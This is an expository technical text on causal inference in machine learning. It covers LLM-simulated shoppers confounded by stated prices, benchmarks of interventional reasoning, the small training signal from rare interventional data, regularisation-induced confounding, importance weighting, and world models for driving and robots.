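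### Simulated shoppers and the stated price

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to simulate people in surveys and experiments. A typical prompt describes a product, states a price and asks whether a customer would buy it. The researcher sets the price, but the prompt reads like a description of an ordinary shop.

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested this with 40 grocery and household products. They varied each price from zero to twice the regular price in 11 steps and drew 50 answers per prompt from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For comparison, they surveyed 1,000 people chosen to represent the US population and excluded nine of them. Each person saw all 40 products at random prices.

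Human demand fell as the price rose, whereas the model's demand first rose and then fell. Leaving out the price of zero, which is rare in real shops, did not remove the initial rise.

The researchers also asked the model to fill in details the prompt had left out. When they stated a higher price, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and more days until the product expired. These associations are reasonable in ordinary data, because an expensive carton of milk probably comes from an expensive shop. But in an experiment, changing the price tag does not change what the customer paid for the last purchase.

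These details play the role of θ. A low price becomes evidence of milk that is about to expire, and a high price becomes evidence that the alternatives are expensive too. Both inferences would weaken or reverse the normal effect of price. Gui and Toubia express this with a simple linear model in which purchases equal β × price + U, where U covers everything else. The slope in observational data is then

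β + Cov(U, price) / Var(price)

and only β is the effect of changing the price. They did not measure how much of the inverted U comes from the imagined details, so other weaknesses of the model may contribute.

The usual way to deal with confounders is to hold them fixed. Giving the simulated customers an age, an income and other demographic details improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it. A prompt can only fix the details it mentions, and the rest can still vary with the price. Mentioning a detail can also make simulated customers more attentive to it than real shoppers are. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included a competitor's price of $8.26, simulated customers bought if Coca-Cola cost no more than that and otherwise refused.

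In a further test, Gui and Toubia added personal details step by step and compared the predictions with another survey. With 14 demographic variables, the mean absolute error in the purchase probability was 0.225. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097, but the error rose to 0.203 with 25 variables and was 0.193 with 30. They suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. However, they added the variables in only one order, so the later variables may have been less helpful.

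They trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that the price happens to be $5 or that somebody set it to $5. The two meanings lead to different answers, but the model gets the same text for both, so no model can answer both correctly. Thomas's proof about observationally equivalent systems has the same structure.

The proposed solution is to tell the model about the experiment. The revised prompt states that the price is drawn at random from a given range and that the customer does not know this. It reduced the error in every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and including reasoning models, by between 1% and more than 60%. Some of the gain may come from a change of role, because the revised prompt also asks the model to be an expert in predicting customer behavior, while the original asked it to be a customer.

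Even with the design stated, gpt-4o-mini's error was still 0.397, so the ambiguity was far from its only problem. Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) helped much more. The researchers fine-tuned the model on survey answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In some runs they added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases, which are purely observational and include no decisions not to buy.

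| Fine-tuning data | Error, design not stated in test | Error, design stated in test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, design not stated | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, design stated | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, design not stated | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, design stated | 0.145 | 0.120 |

The Amazon records seriously harmed performance only when neither the training prompts nor the test prompts mentioned the experiment. The description of the experiment's design works like a regime label, an input that indicates whether a sample comes from an intervention. Without it, the model has to infer whether the question is about observational or interventional data.

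### Do language models distinguish observing from setting?

The shoppers' prompt did not specify that anybody had set the price. Other tests include explicit questions about interventions, and language models score high on some of these tests.

*Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a test of which causal relations in a graph an intervention changes. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) hypothesized that models of the GPT-4 generation had only "level-1" causal reasoning, the kind that works on widely discussed topics. But models of that period were already good at revising probabilities from evidence. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude showed "explaining away", in which learning that one cause of an event is present makes another cause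 less likely. For example, if the lawn is wet and we see that the sprinkler is on, rain becomes less likely. This is correct conditioning, but the same step produces the conditional answer when somebody has set the value and the query calls for the interventional one.

Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built *CausalT5k*, a benchmark of 5,147 cases that can reveal this error. Each case describes a situation and makes a causal claim about it, often based only on an association. Labels show which cases concern associations, interventions or counterfactuals, so the researchers can tell when a model answers an interventional question with associational evidence. They call this "rung collapse" and report that some of it remains as models get larger.

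A model could avoid treating associations as causal by rejecting every causal claim. Geng and colleagues therefore also measured how often models accept claims backed by a valid design such as a randomised trial, and found that some models reject too many of them.

Current models get high scores on CLadder, a program that Jin and colleagues released in 2023 to generate yes-or-no causal questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used it to generate 9,866 new questions. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%, compared with 55.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 71.0% for the original GPT-4. On questions about average treatment effects, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% correctly.

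Those treatment-effect questions barely test the difference between conditioning and intervening. Many of them give the observed probability of the outcome with and without the treatment, then ask whether setting the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Clarke and colleagues show that comparing the first two probabilities in the question gives the right answer almost every time, so a model that always returned the conditional answer would score almost perfectly. It would get our hospital example wrong, because the observed probabilities there suggest the opposite of the treatment's real effect, but CLadder seldom produces such reversals for these questions.

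The rest of the benchmark has similar weaknesses. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using surface features such as question length and certain phrases. When the researchers removed the causal graph and background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they also removed essential probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

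Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. Their results show that a high score does not require causal reasoning. But a competent reasoner who had to answer yes or no without the necessary information would also rely on whatever clues remained, so the experiment does not show how the models answer complete questions.

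Another possibility is that models recognise familiar facts. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced variable names in CLadder questions with placeholders, such as X1 for "smoking", and kept everything else the same. In five small models, accuracy on interventional questions fell by 7.6 points on average, while accuracy on observational questions did not fall. The drop was largest for topics with well-known causal stories, such as vaccines (21.3 points). Llama 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 lost 5.0 to 9.8 points on interventional questions.

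The models in this test had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning seems to make names matter much less. When Clarke and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a version of CLadder with made-up words as names, it scored 94.1%, about the same as on ordinary questions.

### Agents that can run experiments

Agents can learn what an intervention does by trying it. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents access to simulated systems that they could observe or change. In one set of tasks, the question states what the agent needs to compare, for example whether setting one variable affects another. In the other, a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has started to perform badly, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a repair among about 25 controls. The causal role of each control is random, so background knowledge helps little, and the recorded correlations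 are often misleading.

| Model | Stated questions answered correctly | Repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 43% |

Some of the stated questions are about plain observations, and the scores are for one agent design, which may suit some models better than others. To be accepted, a repair must achieve at least 90% of the best possible improvement and come with a largely correct causal explanation.

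Giving the conditional answer is only one of several causes of the failed repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 38% of the systems in which the observed correlation had the wrong sign, compared with 53% of those with an ordinary confounded correlation. It repaired only 2% of the systems with two independent faults. GPT-6 Astra repaired only 6% of those, although it tested a relevant control in the right direction in about 90% of attempts across all systems. It failed mostly because it missed a second control or the right dose.

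Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. Giving GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its acceptance rate from 41% to 56%. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found working repairs for 51% of the systems, while GPT-6 Astra found them for 53%. Correlations are a reasonable guide to what to try first, as long as an experiment follows.

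### Whether text can teach a model about interventions

Language models can learn interventional probabilities from passive text, because the text often describes experiments. Suppose a medical journal reports that 65% of patients recovered in a trial that treated everybody. A model that learns to reproduce the article has learned P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), even though it only observed text. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that records of treatment and recovery usually don't determine the effect of treatment, because the article also reports the result of an intervention. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) expresses the common view that language models capture only P(Y | X) because they learn from passive text, but this is true only of the distribution over the words themselves.

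The web will contain both the hospital's 0.45 and the trial's 0.65, so the prompt has to make clear which one we want. A question about a causal effect points to the trial's figure, but a prompt that only describes a treated patient fits the hospital's better, just as the shoppers' prompt fitted ordinary shops.

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measured how much language models know about the effects of real treatments. The test uses 878 comparisons between a treatment group and a control group, from 655 trials whose results appeared in 2023 or later. The model reads the trial's plan and predicts the difference in outcomes, once with the treatments named and once with them hidden. Koyun defines interventional skill as the share of the hidden-treatment error that disappears when the treatments are named:

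interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with treatments named) / (squared error with treatments hidden)

Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was 57% lower than that of always guessing the average difference when it was given the treatments, and 46% lower when it was not. Its interventional skill is therefore 1 − 0.43/0.54 = 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.31. Most of its accuracy came from predicting what usually happens in trials of that kind. But it made some use of the treatment, and swapping the two groups in the prompt reversed the sign of its prediction in 86% of cases.

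Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B each had a skill of 0.08, barely distinguishable from zero. A conventional model that Koyun trained on about 3,100 earlier comparisons scored −0.12, so naming the treatments made its predictions slightly worse. Claude Sonnet 5's skill of 0.20 probably understates its knowledge of drugs, since the rest of a trial plan often reveals the treatment. A language model could name the class of drug from the plans with hidden treatments 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

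Some of this skill may be memory of published results. Koyun could rule out memory only for Llama 3.1 70B, on 217 comparisons from trials that finished after the model's training data ended. The model's skill on those comparisons was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to show whether its skill depends on memory. Remembering a trial's result is still interventional knowledge, but it does not help with a drug that nobody has tested.

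When a model has no published result to recall, it has to work out the effect from other knowledge, and correct causal knowledge alone is not enough. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model with the wrong observational distribution is not guaranteed to answer interventional queries correctly. For example, a model may have the right recovery rates for treated patients, 0.4 for severe cases and 0.9 for mild ones, and adjust for severity. If it puts the share of severe cases at 80% instead of the true 50%, it will predict a recovery rate of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 instead of 0.65.

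Observational evidence in the prompt can also override what a model has learned from interventions. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on text records from simulated systems. In the 50 test systems, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. Each prompt contained four records, and the networks had to predict Y after X was set to various values. The three networks below learned only from interventional targets, but with different kinds of record in their prompts.

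| Records in the prompt | Correct direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observational, half interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The reversals are the conditional answer, and the nearly flat responses are the insensitive answer. The network had little chance of answering correctly from observational records alone, because four such records cannot show how a hidden confounder affects the data. The results from the mixed prompts are more informative, since those prompts included interventions on X itself. Doubling the number of interventional records did not solve the problem. When Xun instead deleted the observational records from the mixed network's prompts, without retraining it, the network got the direction right in 7 of 9 systems.

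Changing the training mixture had no such effect. With observational prompts, raising the share of interventional training samples from 0% to 100% made the predictions respond more strongly to X, but usually still in the wrong direction. These networks had about 26 million parameters, far fewer than commercial language models. In a version with 930 million parameters, 32% of the responses to mixed prompts were still reversed, compared with 6% for prompts containing only interventional records.

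## Why rare interventions contribute little to training

Experiments usually cost more to run than ordinary records cost to collect, so datasets that combine the two tend to contain few interventional samples. Fitting those samples poorly therefore adds little to a network's training loss. Ordinary regularisation and weak overlap make the problem worse, and giving the rare samples more weight only partly fixes it.

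### The pooled loss

Suppose a fraction ε of the training samples come from interventions and the rest are observational. Training on all of them together minimises the pooled loss

L = (1 − ε) × L_obs + ε × L_int

where L_obs and L_int are the average negative log-likelihoods of the two kinds of sample. A flexible model that receives a regime label can fit both distributions and bring both terms to their minimum.

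Now take a model that ignores the label and returns the observational distribution every time. Its L_obs is still at the minimum. Its L_int is too high by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P_int ‖ P_obs), which is the average of log(P_int / P_obs) over interventional samples. Ignoring the label therefore raises the pooled loss by

ε × D(P_int ‖ P_obs)

This is an upper limit, because a model without the label can do slightly better by predicting a mixture of the two distributions.

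In the hospital example, suppose 1% of the records come from a trial that treats a random half of its patients, and the model predicts recovery from treatment without knowing severity. The recovery rate among treated patients is 0.65 in the trial and 0.45 in the ordinary records, so the divergence is

0.65 × ln(0.65/0.45) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.55) = 0.081

Untreated patients recover at a rate of 0.55 in the trial and 0.75 in the observational data, so a model that predicts the observational rate for them incurs an extra loss of 0.094 nats per trial record (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). The average over treated and untreated patients is 0.087 nats. Because trial records make up 1% of the data, learning the trial's result lowers the average loss by only about 0.0009 nats, even though that result reverses the apparent effect of the treatment. This is about 0.14%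 of the average loss, which is near 0.63 nats because treatment alone is a poor predictor of recovery. The average loss on a batch of 256 records varies by about 0.02 nats from batch to batch, more than 20 times the reduction.

The data still contain the information, since the difference adds up to 87 nats over 100,000 records, more than enough for a formal statistical test to detect. But the improvement in the average loss is so small that a penalty on the model's parameters can easily outweigh it, and stopping training early can easily prevent it.

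A small difference in loss also does not prove that a model has failed to learn something. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) examines data that fall into several Gaussian clusters. At a single noise level, the probability the model gives each cluster can have almost no effect on the loss. Diffusion models still learn the right proportions because they train at many noise levels, and the loss is sensitive to the proportions at some of them.

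The signal gets weaker when many interventions share the same small fraction of the data. If the trial's 1% covers 1,000 interventions equally, each one accounts for one record in 100,000. Even with a divergence of 0.087, learning the response to one intervention lowers the pooled loss by less than 0.000001 nats.

With so few samples, a model can even predict more accurately by ignoring the intervention. Suppose 65% of patients recover under one intervention and 60% recover on average across all interventions. Predicting 0.60 for that intervention gives a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. Estimating its recovery rate from n patients who received it gives an expected squared error of 0.65 × 0.35 / n, which is smaller only if n is above 91.

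### Records with one action per situation

In a log of driving or robot control, the same policy often chooses every action. If a car always brakes at red lights, the log never shows what happens when it doesn't brake. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about such data. The paper is about robot world models, which predict how a scene will develop after a given action.

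Let each record contain a context x, an action a and an outcome y, and suppose the action is always a fixed function of the context, a = π(x). Take any predictor f(x, a), however good. Now define a second predictor that never looks at the action:

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

In every record, a equals π(x), so h(x) = f(x, a) and the two predictors have the same loss. A model can therefore fit the data without learning what other actions would do. Overlap fails completely here, as it did for the lamp with two switches.

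This result allows a trained network to be insensitive but does not show that it will be. As Xu and colleagues point out, parameter sharing, regularisation and information from related contexts may still produce good predictions for actions that are not in the log. The result also does not apply if the policy sometimes chooses actions at random.

Many predictors that use the action also fit the data equally well, and most of them are wrong. Suppose the action always equals the context (a = x) and the outcome is always 2x. The predictor w₁x + w₂a fits perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1, attributing half of the outcome to the action. This underestimates the action's effect if the outcome depends only on the action, and overestimates it if the outcome depends only on the context.

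Xu and colleagues also show what it takes to rule out the action-blind predictor. Suppose the data include m pairs in which two different actions follow the same context, one succeeding and the other failing. A predictor that ignores the action must give both members of a pair the same probability of success. The best it can do is 1/2, which costs log 2 for each record. Over a dataset of n records, the average loss from these pairs is at least

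(2m / n) × log 2

A predictor that uses the action can bring this part of the loss close to zero if the outcomes are consistent. Ignoring the action then adds about 0.69 nats of loss per paired record, compared with 0.087 for a record from the hospital trial. So a few hundred well-chosen contrasts can contribute more to training than thousands of ordinary experiments with noisy outcomes. However, the proof assumes identical contexts, which are hard to arrange on a physical robot.

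### How regularisation shrinks treatment effects

Regularisation discourages complicated or extreme solutions, usually by penalising large parameters. Ridge regression, the simplest case, minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. For a yes-or-no treatment that is uncorrelated with the other inputs, this multiplies the estimated effect by

S / (S + λ), where S = n × p × (1 − p)

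Here n is the number of samples and p is the share who received the treatment, so S measures how much the treatment varies in the data. With a penalty of 100 and 1,000 samples, if half are treated, S is 250 and the estimated effect is 250/350, or about 71%, of its true size. If 1% are treated, S is 9.9 and the estimate is about 9% of the true size. The true effect of +0.10 in the hospital example would appear as 0.071 in the first case and 0.009 in the second, which is practically the insensitive answer.

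Each intervention's difference from the overall average also shrinks to about 9% when 1,000 samples cover 100 interventions with ten samples each.

If the penalty were fixed, more data would solve the problem. With 100,000 samples, the model would learn 91% of the effect of a treatment given to 1% of patients. But deep-learning software usually adds the penalty to the average loss instead of the sum, which is equivalent to increasing the penalty as the dataset grows. The model then learns only 9% of the treatment's effect, however many samples it trains on.

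Stopping training early has a similar result. Plain gradient descent learns an isolated effect about 25 times more slowly when 1% of samples are treated than when 50% are. By the time it has learned 95% of the common treatment's effect, it has learned about 11% of the rare one's. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter reduce this gap.

Statisticians know the problem from estimating treatment effects. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) uses the name S-learner for a method that fits a single model with the treatment as an ordinary input. The estimated effect is the change in the model's prediction when the treatment input goes from 0 to 1. A generative model that takes the intervention as one more input works the same way. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026)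 states that the S-learner's main limitation is that the model may not use the treatment input.

Rare interventions contribute little to training mainly when their effect is also small relative to everything else that predicts the outcome. Künzel and colleagues describe a simulation with only ten treated units but a large effect. When they used a random forest as the single model, 97.5% of its trees split on the treatment first.

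The T-learner fits separate models to treated and untreated samples, so the treatment cannot be left out. But it can produce spurious differences. In the same simulation, the true effect was 1 for everybody. With ten treated units, an analyst would sensibly fit a straight line to the treated group, while the large control group supported a curve with jumps. Subtracting one from the other gave an effect with jumps that did not exist. Künzel and colleagues' X-learner instead uses each group's model to fill in the other group's missing outcomes, then fits a model to the resulting effects. It can recover a simple effect even when the outcomes follow a complicated pattern.

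So far the treatment has been unrelated to the other inputs. If there is confounding, regularisation can produce the conditional answer even when every confounder is in the data. The recovery rate in the hospital example is exactly 0.8 + 0.1 × treatment − 0.5 × severity, so an unpenalised linear regression on treatment and severity finds the right effect. With 1,000 records and a penalty of 100, the expected estimates are:

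| Coefficients penalised | Estimated effect of treatment |
|---|---|
| None | +0.10 |
| Treatment and severity | −0.06 |
| Severity only | −0.11 |
| Severity left out of the model | −0.30 |

The last row gives the conditional answer, and both penalised regressions move towards it. Treatment and severity have a correlation of 0.8, so when the penalty shrinks the severity coefficient, the treatment coefficient picks up part of severity's effect.

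Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues introduced the term "regularization-induced confounding" for this in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016). In one simulation, the true effect was 0.1, one real confounder had a correlation of 0.7 with the treatment, and most of the other candidate controls were irrelevant. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 samples each, a standard method that shrinks the controls' coefficients overestimated the effect by 0.048 on average. Leaving out the confounder would have produced an overestimate of 0.07, so shrinkage undid about two thirds of the adjustment. The method's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 35% of the time, compared with 96% for ordinary least squares.

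They address this by modeling the treatment as well as the outcome. They first predict the treatment from the controls, then estimate the treatment's effect from the part the controls do not predict. That part is nearly unrelated to the controls, so shrinking the controls' coefficients does little damage to the estimate. In the same simulation, the bias fell to 0.002 and interval coverage rose to 96%.

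The problem also affects flexible models. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) simulates doctors who give a heart drug to the patients with the worst outlook, which depends on whether one blood-pressure reading exceeds another. A tree needs many splits to represent that diagonal boundary but only one to separate treated from untreated patients, so a prior that favours small trees leads the model to attribute part of the difference in outlook to the drug. Over 200 datasets of 250 patients, with a true effect of 1, the bias was 0.27. A modified method, which mainly adds each patient's estimated probability of treatment as an input, reduced the bias to 0.14 and raised interval coverage from 65% to 95%. The example was designed to be hard for trees, and other models might do better on it. But *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) warns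 of the same danger from confounders that affect the outcome only weakly, since strong shrinkage tends to remove them.

### Weak overlap and effective sample size

A large observational dataset can contain very little information about an intervention. Effective sample size is a measure of how much is left after weighting. For samples with weights w, it is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal. It shrinks as the weights become more unequal, because a few samples then determine most of the result.

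In the hospital example, 450 severe cases and 50 mild ones received the treatment, and inverse-propensity weighting gives each severe case a weight of 1/0.9 and each mild case a weight of 1/0.1. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,556, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 5,556 = 180, or 36% of the 500 treated patients. If doctors treated 99% of severe cases and 1% of mild ones, the treated group would contain 495 severe cases and 5 mild ones, and the effective sample size would be about 20, or 4%. Matching the precision of 500 randomly treated patients would then take about 12,600 treated patients from the ordinary records.

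These figures assume that outcomes vary about equally in all groups and that severity is the only confounder. If the records do not include severity, the weights are unavailable.

Weak overlap is a bigger problem when a model has to estimate the weights for a whole distribution. *Causal Density Functions* (Mahadevan, 2026) studies the ratio of the interventional density to the observational density. In theory, weighting observational samples by this ratio turns any observational average into the interventional one. But the ratio can be huge where observational samples are rare, so small errors in the estimated observational density become large errors in the weights.

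Mahadevan estimated both densities with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn simple noise into samples and can calculate each sample's density. On a synthetic Gaussian dataset, the reweighted mean was still off by about 2.0. Mahadevan did not record the error without weights, so the experiments do not show whether the weights helped. When an intervention sets a continuous variable to one exact value, the ratio for the full joint distribution usually does not exist, because that value has probability zero in the observational data.

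### Giving rare samples more weight

One remedy for rarity is to repeat the interventional samples or multiply their loss by a constant. If 1% of the samples are interventional, multiplying their loss by 99 gives them as much influence as all the others together.

How much this helps depends on whether the model has a regime label. Without one, the model in the hospital example can only average the two regimes. If both have equal weight, it predicts a recovery rate of (0.45 + 0.65)/2 = 0.55 for treated patients and (0.75 + 0.55)/2 = 0.65 for untreated ones, so the treatment still appears harmful. The predicted effect has the right sign only if the trial gets more than three quarters of the total weight.

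If each example is labelled as observational or interventional and the model is flexible enough, it can fit both regimes at any positive weighting, so changing the weights does not change the best solution. Reweighting can still help by counteracting regularisation or speeding up training.

In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested the case without a label. They generated two-dimensional points from two binary variables, A and B. In observational samples B always equals A, whereas in interventional samples they set B at random. The task was to predict A from a point's position, which is always possible in principle. But B is easier to determine from the position, and in the observational samples it predicts A just as well.

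A network trained on 40,000 samples, 400 of them interventional, predicted A correctly for almost 100% of observational points but only 58.6% of interventional ones. Always guessing the more common value of A would score about 60%. Sampling both kinds equally raised accuracy on interventional points to 68.7% and lowered it on observational ones to 93.2%.

Rarity was only part of the problem. In further experiments, the network still scored only 76.9% on interventional points when half of the training samples were interventional. Penalising any statistical dependence between the network's internal representations of A and B on interventional samples improved the results. With this penalty and resampling, the network scored 78.4% with 1% interventional data and 88.5% with half. Unlike reweighting, the penalty uses the fact that an intervention makes B independent of A.

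Repetition also barely helped a robot world model trained on too few failures. When Xu, Hu and colleagues repeated the failures already in its training data, the model rated 78.3% of failing action sequences as likely successes, compared with 79.5% without repetition.

Repeating samples adds no information, and it makes the result depend on very few of them. Suppose the ridge regression with 1,000 samples and a penalty of 100 is now fitted to a randomised trial that treats only ten patients. Giving those ten a weight of 99 raises the share of the effect that survives shrinkage from 9% to 83%. But the average recovery rate of ten patients has a standard error of 0.15, larger than the effect of 0.10. The typical (root mean squared) error of the estimated effect is 0.09 without weights, nearly all of it from shrinkage, and 0.13 with weights, nearly all of it from noise. Weighting therefore replaces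 an estimate that is reliably too small with one that often has the wrong sign. Doubly robust methods, which combine weights with a model of the outcome, can reduce this noise but not remove it.

Importance weights can also lose their effect as a large classifier trains. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many images a network labelled as dogs, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weights no longer did. The same happened with a language model that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases.

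The likely reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly. It can then keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident about all of them, so it never has to give up accuracy on one example to gain it on another. No finite set of parameters minimizes the loss. For linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, the boundary provably ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so its position depends on where the examples are and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a more general mathematical account.

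Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restored some of the importance weights' influence, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on the same kind of images. Penalising parameters is an awkward remedy because the influence of an importance weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Another solution is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that importance weights keep their influence on linear classifiers that fit every example if the loss falls more slowly than the usual exponential rate as confidence increases.

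None of these experiments involved density models, and the argument only partly applies to them. A density model has to divide a total probability of 1 among all outcomes, so raising the probability of one sample lowers that of others. Some treated patients in the hospital records recover and others do not, so no prediction can fit both groups perfectly. The best prediction is therefore a specific probability between 0 and 1, which depends on the sample weights. Even a model that memorises a whole dataset gives each distinct sample a probability in proportion to its weight.

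The argument for classifiers applies again when the model conditions on something that never repeats, such as the last few seconds of video. Each context then has only one recorded outcome, and a large enough network can fit them all without trade-offs. Weighting the examples should therefore matter less, particularly late in training.

There is little direct evidence on whether giving rare interventions more weight in the loss improves generative models. *Training Flow Matching* (2026) finds that loss weights clearly affect the quality of models that learn to turn noise into images. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) argues that weights are not essential in theory for a fully trained text-diffusion model but are useful in practice. Both papers weight noise levels rather than samples, and the gene-weighted losses of some perturbation models prioritize certain outputs rather than rare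 interventions.

### The relative value of the two kinds of sample

Rare interventions are easily lost among observational samples. Leaving the observational samples out may be better, depending on the question and on what is scarce.

*The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest version of the problem, in which two variables follow a linear Gaussian model with no hidden confounder. A Bayesian learner has to decide whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither affects the other. Observational data alone cannot determine the direction, but when interventional samples make up a fixed share of the data, the probability of error falls exponentially with the total number of samples N, roughly as e^(−N × D), where D depends on the mix of observational and interventional samples.

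Their formula applies to the earlier Gaussian pair in which X causes Y. The table gives D for an intervention that sets X to 5, far outside its usual range, and for one that sets X to 0.25. It also gives the rate per interventional sample, which is D divided by the interventional share.

| Observational share | X set to 5: per sample | X set to 5: per interventional sample | X set to 0.25: per sample | X set to 0.25: per interventional sample |
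|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.81 | 2.01 | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| 50% | 1.34 | 2.67 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 5.16 | 0.020 | 0.201 |

If both kinds of sample cost the same, the best mixture for the strong intervention contains hardly any observational data. Under the weak intervention, Y barely changes, and observational samples help establish how X and Y normally vary, so the best mixture is about 31% observational. Lungu and colleagues show that such a mixture is best only if the intervention is weaker than the natural variation in X and the effect of X is neither very weak nor very strong compared with the noise.

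When an intervention sets the effect, Y, rather than the cause, X, a model always needs both observational and interventional data. Setting Y leaves X unchanged, as it would if the two were unrelated. Observational samples show that they are related, and interventional samples show that Y does not cause X.

Observational samples are often very easy to collect, while the number of experiments is fixed. The relevant columns are then the ones that give values per interventional sample, and these values rise as the observational share rises. This does not contradict the pooled-loss calculation, because a Bayesian learner that knows which samples are interventional and considers only three possible structures uses every sample correctly, while a neural network trained with a penalty for a limited time may not.

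Observational data can also help estimate the size of an effect despite hidden confounding. *Combining Interventional and Observational Data Using Causal Reductions* (Ilse, Forré and colleagues, 2021) starts from the bounds that such data impose, such as the range of 0.225 to 0.725 for the hospital's recovery rate if everybody received the treatment. If eight of the ten patients treated in a small trial recover, the bounds lower the estimate from 0.8 to 0.725. With a larger trial, the estimate will usually lie within the bounds anyway, so the observational data no longer change it.

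The benefit is greatest when nearly everyone in the records was treated the same way. If none of them received a new drug, their recovery rate is the recovery rate without it. A trial of the drug then needs no untreated group and can be half the size, provided its patients and conditions resemble those in the records.

For continuous variables, Ilse and colleagues trained normalizing flows on simulated systems with hidden confounders. Their model uses the same outcome equation for observational and interventional samples, but links the hidden confounders to the treatment only in the observational ones. The training loss is averaged separately over each kind of sample and the two averages are added, so a small interventional dataset has as much influence as a large observational one.

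Ilse and colleagues compared their model, which learned from both observational and interventional samples, with one that learned from interventional samples alone. In 13 of 15 simulated systems, adding 1,000 observational samples substantially reduced the number of interventional samples needed for the same accuracy, often by a factor of two to three. The savings shrank as the number of interventional samples grew. In one system, adding the observational data reduced accuracy, so that a model trained with 100 interventional samples did only about as well as one trained on 30 interventional samples alone. Ilse and colleagues do not know whether the gains come from real constraints between the two distributions or from the observational data acting as a regulariser. A model trained only on the interventional samples is therefore a useful comparison whenever there are enough of them to fit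 one.

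## World models for driving and robots that predict ordinary outcomes for bad actions

In driving and robotics, a world model often predicts the result of an action as a short video. Engineers can use the model to compare actions without trying them, which is cheaper than testing on a real robot and far safer than testing in a real car. But the comparison helps only if the model predicts bad results for bad actions, and its training data usually contain very few examples of bad actions.

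### How a video model learns about actions

Most of the models discussed here are diffusion models. Their developers cut recordings into clips a few seconds long and pair each clip with the action taken during it, such as the path a car followed or the commands that moved a robot's arm. They compress each clip, add random noise, and train a network to recover the clean clip using the noisy clip, the opening frame and the action. The loss is the squared difference between the recovered clip and the real one.

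After training, the network can turn pure noise into a video for any opening frame and any path. A planner generates a video for each candidate path, scores the videos for collisions, progress and comfort, and picks the path whose video scores best.

During training, the model sees only paths that drivers took. Its predictions for a path that a planner imposes are therefore reliable only if the frames show everything relevant that the driver knew and if drivers sometimes took such a path in similar scenes (overlap).

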